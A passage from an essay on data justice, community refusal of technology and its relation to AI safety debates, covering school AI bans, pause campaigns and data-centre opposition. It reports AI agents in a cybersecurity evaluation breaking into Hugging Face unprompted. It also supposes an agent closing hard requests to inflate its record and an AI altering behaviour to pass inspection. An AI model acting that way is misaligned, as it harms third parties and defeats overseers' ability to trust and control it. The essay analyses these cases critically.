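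A ban that covers many schools on paper may not keep AI out of their classrooms. In Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026), the Stanford education professor Victor Lee doubts that a school can simply switch off generative AI, since search engines, design software and translation tools all contain it. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with the AI summaries in search results, but they will still see them. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that some educators also fear losing tools that help students with special needs or those learning English. New York has made exceptions for both groups. Administrators can also reverse a ban as easily as they impose one. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks soon after its release in late 2022, then changed course and set up an AI policy office.

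Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, supports restrictions but would prefer schools or communities to set them, because families in a large district want different things. Her proposal is closer to Gangadharan's idea of deciding together, but individual schools or communities would have much less leverage over suppliers than a district of New York's size.

### Exit, voice and the demand for data

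Other critics question the field's aims. In *The politics of data justice*, Akbari (2024) argues that many participatory approaches offer people only "exit or voice", the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for leaving an institution or complaining to it. Akbari thinks this ignores how datafication dehumanises people, and notes that scholars have said little about what participation could mean under an authoritarian government.

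Akbari criticizes data justice in general, and only some of the criticism applies to Gangadharan. Leaving social media is a form of exit, and a counterpublic that returns with demands is using its voice. But between the two, the group's members also work out for themselves what is wrong and what they want. Akbari's remedy draws on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who wanted oppressed people to learn by examining their own situation, and the *Digital defense playbook* workshops already look much like this kind of learning.

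The point about authoritarian states is harder to answer. Gangadharan's fieldwork comes from the United States and Europe, where residents can usually meet, sue and publish. Where police may arrest people for organising, a group has much less chance of returning with demands, and private evasion may be the only form of refusal left. Her broad definition of refusal includes such evasion but does not explain how it would change the system.

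Dencik argues that governments, companies and many campaigners have turned data justice into a matter of individual rights and market solutions, such as rights over one's own data, corporate ethics codes and products advertised as trustworthy. Dencik wants to return to collective action, and treats Gangadharan and Niklas's argument as part of the remedy. The criticism applies to refusal when it amounts to personal choice, and James and colleagues fear that powerful institutions could dismiss dissent by telling people to "just say no". But individual rights can still be useful. When campaigners in the Netherlands used human rights law to defeat SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, everyone subject to it benefited.

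A harsher criticism is that data justice scholars describe injustice instead of undoing it. People who live under surveillance already know that it harms them, so another account of their suffering may help academics more than it helps them. The European interview study is open to this criticism because it mainly reports how organisations talk about discrimination. Our Data Bodies is less open to it because the team turned its interviews into workshops and materials that residents could use, though it is still unknown whether those workshops undid any injustice.

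If refusal means rejecting unfair terms, it need not conflict with the aims of groups that want more data, like the European organisations that asked for ethnic statistics. Zong and Matias give the example of a First Nations community that makes governments and academics follow its own research policies. Such a community can supply data and still refuse to let outsiders decide how to use it.

Refusal and community-led action become difficult when members of a community disagree. Suppose a city wants to find out whether its police stop Black residents more often than others. Some residents want complete records as proof, while others don't trust the city with any more information about them. If enough people withhold their data, the figures become less reliable for those who need them. Dencik cites the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that democratic institutions should weigh such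 competing interests because data about one person also affects others. Gangadharan's definition of refusal allows for both groups, but it doesn't specify who should decide between them.

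## Do these approaches address AI safety concerns?

Gangadharan does not appear to have publicly discussed catastrophic risk, AI safety policy or AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). LSE lists surveillance, data profiling and media justice among her areas of expertise, but none of these subjects. No title in LSE's list of her publications mentions them either, though the list's latest entry dates from 2020. The *Justice, Equity and Technology playbook* (2025), from the European project of that name, which she co-leads, is about confronting police technologies. The arguments about AI safety therefore come from other people, and any view on AI safety drawn from her work is an inference.

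Gangadharan came closest to writing about future AI in a 2016 blog post, *Digital Exclusion and the Robot Revolution*. She imagined a woman who leaves prison after twenty years and has to compete with robots for work as a waitress, shelf stacker or driver. She also worried about software that pushes workers to dangerous limits, and about internet providers selling usage data that could help payday lenders find customers. In all these examples, the machines do what their owners want. Her remedies included ethical design and tools to catch discriminatory profiling, but by 2019 she had come to distrust technical answers of this kind.

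Gangadharan's 2019 TEDx talk sounds closer to AI safety, because she warned of "control by machines—and the people or institutions behind them". In a post for LSE Business Review, she wanted to stop "governing technologies from getting the better of us". But her cases were search engines, credit scores and housing reviews, where a company or agency is in charge. AI safety researchers also worry about systems that nobody controls.

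### Harms that people cannot opt out of

Refusal works by withholding something an institution needs, such as data, labour, custom or permission to build. A company developing advanced AI may need none of these from the people it puts at risk. In July 2026, according to an August report by the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an incident of this kind as perhaps "the most important early warning shot for AI risk". A neighbourhood could reject every AI product and still rely on a hospital whose computers such agents might attack. If a whole country stopped developing AI, companies elsewhere could continue, and the country's residents would still face the consequences.

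Gangadharan would probably accept the first half of this objection, since her fieldwork documents many people harmed by systems they never chose. The second half is harder to answer from her work, because a group in Detroit can take its demands to the city's police but has no similar way to reach a developer on another continent.

Decentering technology helps with part of the problem. It would shift attention in the break-in from the agents to OpenAI, which chose to run the evaluation and decided how to isolate them. Those decisions matter, and a purely technical account could easily miss them. But they don't explain why the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, or how to build agents that wouldn't.

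Community-centred design has a similar gap. Suppose the tenants of a housing block decide together to use an AI agent to schedule repairs, and they write its instructions. They can decide what the agent should do, but they can't ensure that it does this instead of closing difficult requests to improve its record. That is an alignment problem, and it has to be solved however fairly the tenants reached their decision.

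### Who decides what "safe" means

The example also supports the justice side. An agent that reliably follows instructions could follow the landlord's order to log every complaint as evidence against the tenant who made it. The tenants would disagree with any engineers who called that agent aligned and safe.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made an early version of this case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They thought the field's technical agenda was too narrow, because a system's safety also depends on the organisations and society around it. They argued that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count and which values a safe AI should serve. They also observed that companies were promoting safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

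The British government's AI Safety Summit that November turned this into a political dispute. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) announced an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak from more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and let the companies that built the systems shape the rules. Their examples of harm included workers fired by algorithm and loan applicants profiled by postcode. The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023) announced a rival "People's Summit for AI Safety" two days before the official one, whose organisers applied the word "safety" to harm that was already happening.

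The signatories said that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which is plausible for some measures but not others. A regulator that can inspect hiring algorithms might later use the same staff and legal powers to inspect advanced agents, but a right to appeal against an automated sacking would not help contain those agents.

Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* offers a fuller defence of starting with present problems. It answers the objection that today's fixes won't scale to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) by pointing to aviation, where early inspections developed over decades into strict rules as engineers learned from failures. This is a good argument for testing AI systems and reporting accidents now. The comparison is weaker for a failure too large to recover from, since nobody could use the lesson. An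 AI system, unlike an aircraft, could also change its behaviour to pass an inspection.

A harsher criticism concerns where AI safety came from. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed the editors of a 2024 *First Monday* special issue on AI and power and two of its contributors. One interviewee, Shazeda Ahmed, had studied AI safety as a close-knit community that was gaining influence over the media and policy. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had paid for some computer science professors to take time off teaching for safety research. Ahmed said they thought of the money as just another grant and did not look into the beliefs behind it. Émile Torres, who once worked on AI safety, and Timnit Gebru argued that the leading AI companies grew out of the same utopian movements as the safety field, including transhumanism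 and effective altruism.

This history helps explain who got to set the agenda and why people outside that circle distrust it. It can't show whether the dangers are real, because an insular group with odd beliefs may still be right about a risk. One of the editors, Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the future of AI was "much more mundane" than the utopians imagined. The Hugging Face break-in, two years later, counts against that prediction. The other editor, Jenna Burrell, made a proposal that has held up better. She would apply AI to particular problems, such as diagnosing a disease, because people are more likely to understand and control a system with one job. This is a safety argument that doesn't depend on any view about extinction.

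AI safety research also covers more than the risk of extinction. For *AI safety for everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh systematically reviewed the research literature, most of it peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, including efforts to make models robust to hostile inputs and easier to interpret. They want a broader definition of AI safety, partly because people who doubt the extinction scenarios may otherwise resist useful safety measures.

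Their review is a better response to the charge that safety researchers ignore the present than to Gangadharan's concerns. Research on current systems doesn't necessarily address injustice. For example, a robust and interpretable fraud detector can still single out poor people.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The open letter's signatories called the 2023 summit "overly focused" on speculation about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its control over its future. Many critics go further and argue that such talk draws attention away from people AI is already harming.

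In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested critics' claim that warnings of AI catastrophe make the public worry less about immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

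This is strong evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide up. But the critics' main complaint was about institutions. Even if voters can worry about two things at once, a foundation has a fixed budget and a parliament has limited time. Metcalf told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism, a movement concerned with the far future, spent $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how much "oxygen" that took up. A survey experiment can't test that complaint. Testing it would require tracing how grants, hearings and draft laws changed as existential risk became prominent, and what they would have covered otherwise. Reading a few headlines also differs from following years of news coverage.

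Events after the 2023 summit suggest that existential risk did not dominate the policy agenda for long. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) reports that six months later, twenty-five leading AI scientists complained that governments were still doing too little. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers at the 2025 Paris summit moved away from existential risk. Both camps could reasonably feel that governments had neglected them.

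Some campaigners have tried to address present harms and emerging threats together. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice proposing three US policies to address both. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but concedes that discussing it may draw attention to AI safety, although this could backfire.

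### Pauses and prohibitions as refusal

Tech Policy Press' *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* complains that even people who predict a grim future with artificial general intelligence advise everyone else to acquiesce. That isn't true of those who want to stop it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause their largest AI experiments, which drew over 30,000 signatures, according to Shaastra's *Pause you leap*. Around the same time a Dutch engineer, Joep Meindertsma, began the online discussions that became PauseAI, a volunteer movement with chapters in 15 countries. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

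These are refusals in Gangadharan's sense, at least by inference, because the signatories want a say in what should exist. Like community campaigners, they also oppose the idea that nobody can stop AI. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) takes its title from four ways of challenging AI's supposed inevitability, and is broad enough to cover both groups. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* describes a list of real cases arranged under those four headings. Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from the "Global Majority", a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other places outside the rich West.

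*AI refusal* (Lynch and Dekeyser, 2026) introduces papers that differ on what exactly people refuse when they refuse AI. Pause campaigners and community groups would also differ on this. Campaigners mostly act on predictions about how powerful a system might become, while community groups usually object to what an institution is already doing to them. A ban on superintelligence would not stop police from using facial recognition. A superintelligence that one company controlled perfectly might meet the scientific condition in the 2025 statement and still be intolerable to people who object to concentrated power. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* warns that the industry's current path would disenfranchise much of the public whether or not the technology works well.

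The two groups also give the decision to different people. In a community refusal, the people affected by the system decide. The superintelligence statement gives scientists a veto, which makes sense for a danger that nobody has yet lived through, but restores the expert authority that many advocates of refusal distrust. Its second condition gives the public a veto too, but doesn't define "buy-in". Gangadharan's doctoral research suggests one way to define it. According to LSE, she argued that legitimate policy needs both inclusive official forums and civil society groups and media institutions outside government that help carry public concerns into the decision. By that standard, neither an opinion poll nor a summit with a few invited charities would be enough.

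The pause campaigners are weakest on enforcement. New York's school administrators can switch off a product in their own classrooms, but a ban on superintelligence needs governments to monitor developers and reach an international agreement, because one country that stayed out could defeat it. Developers did not stop in response to the 2023 letter. In August 2025, 63 British parliamentarians backed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which called on Google DeepMind to honour its safety commitments. Even these legislators were relying on publicity, because the commitments were voluntary.

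Data centres give local groups more leverage, because AI companies need local land, water and electricity to build and run them. According to Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI*, at least 142 groups in 24 US states are organising against data centres, and stopping or delaying construction cost technology companies $156 billion in 2025. The article's ten reasons include the environment, labour and policing, but not loss of control over AI. The campaigns may still slow the development of the most advanced AI systems, which need data centres.

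But the $156 billion covers delays as well as cancellations, and a company that one county turns away can try the next. The same article reports that xAI built a gas-powered data centre in Boxtown, a Black neighbourhood in Memphis, and that nitrogen dioxide levels there then rose. If a wealthier community's refusal sends the next data centre to a place like Boxtown, AI development is delayed by a few months and the pollution goes to people with less power to refuse it.
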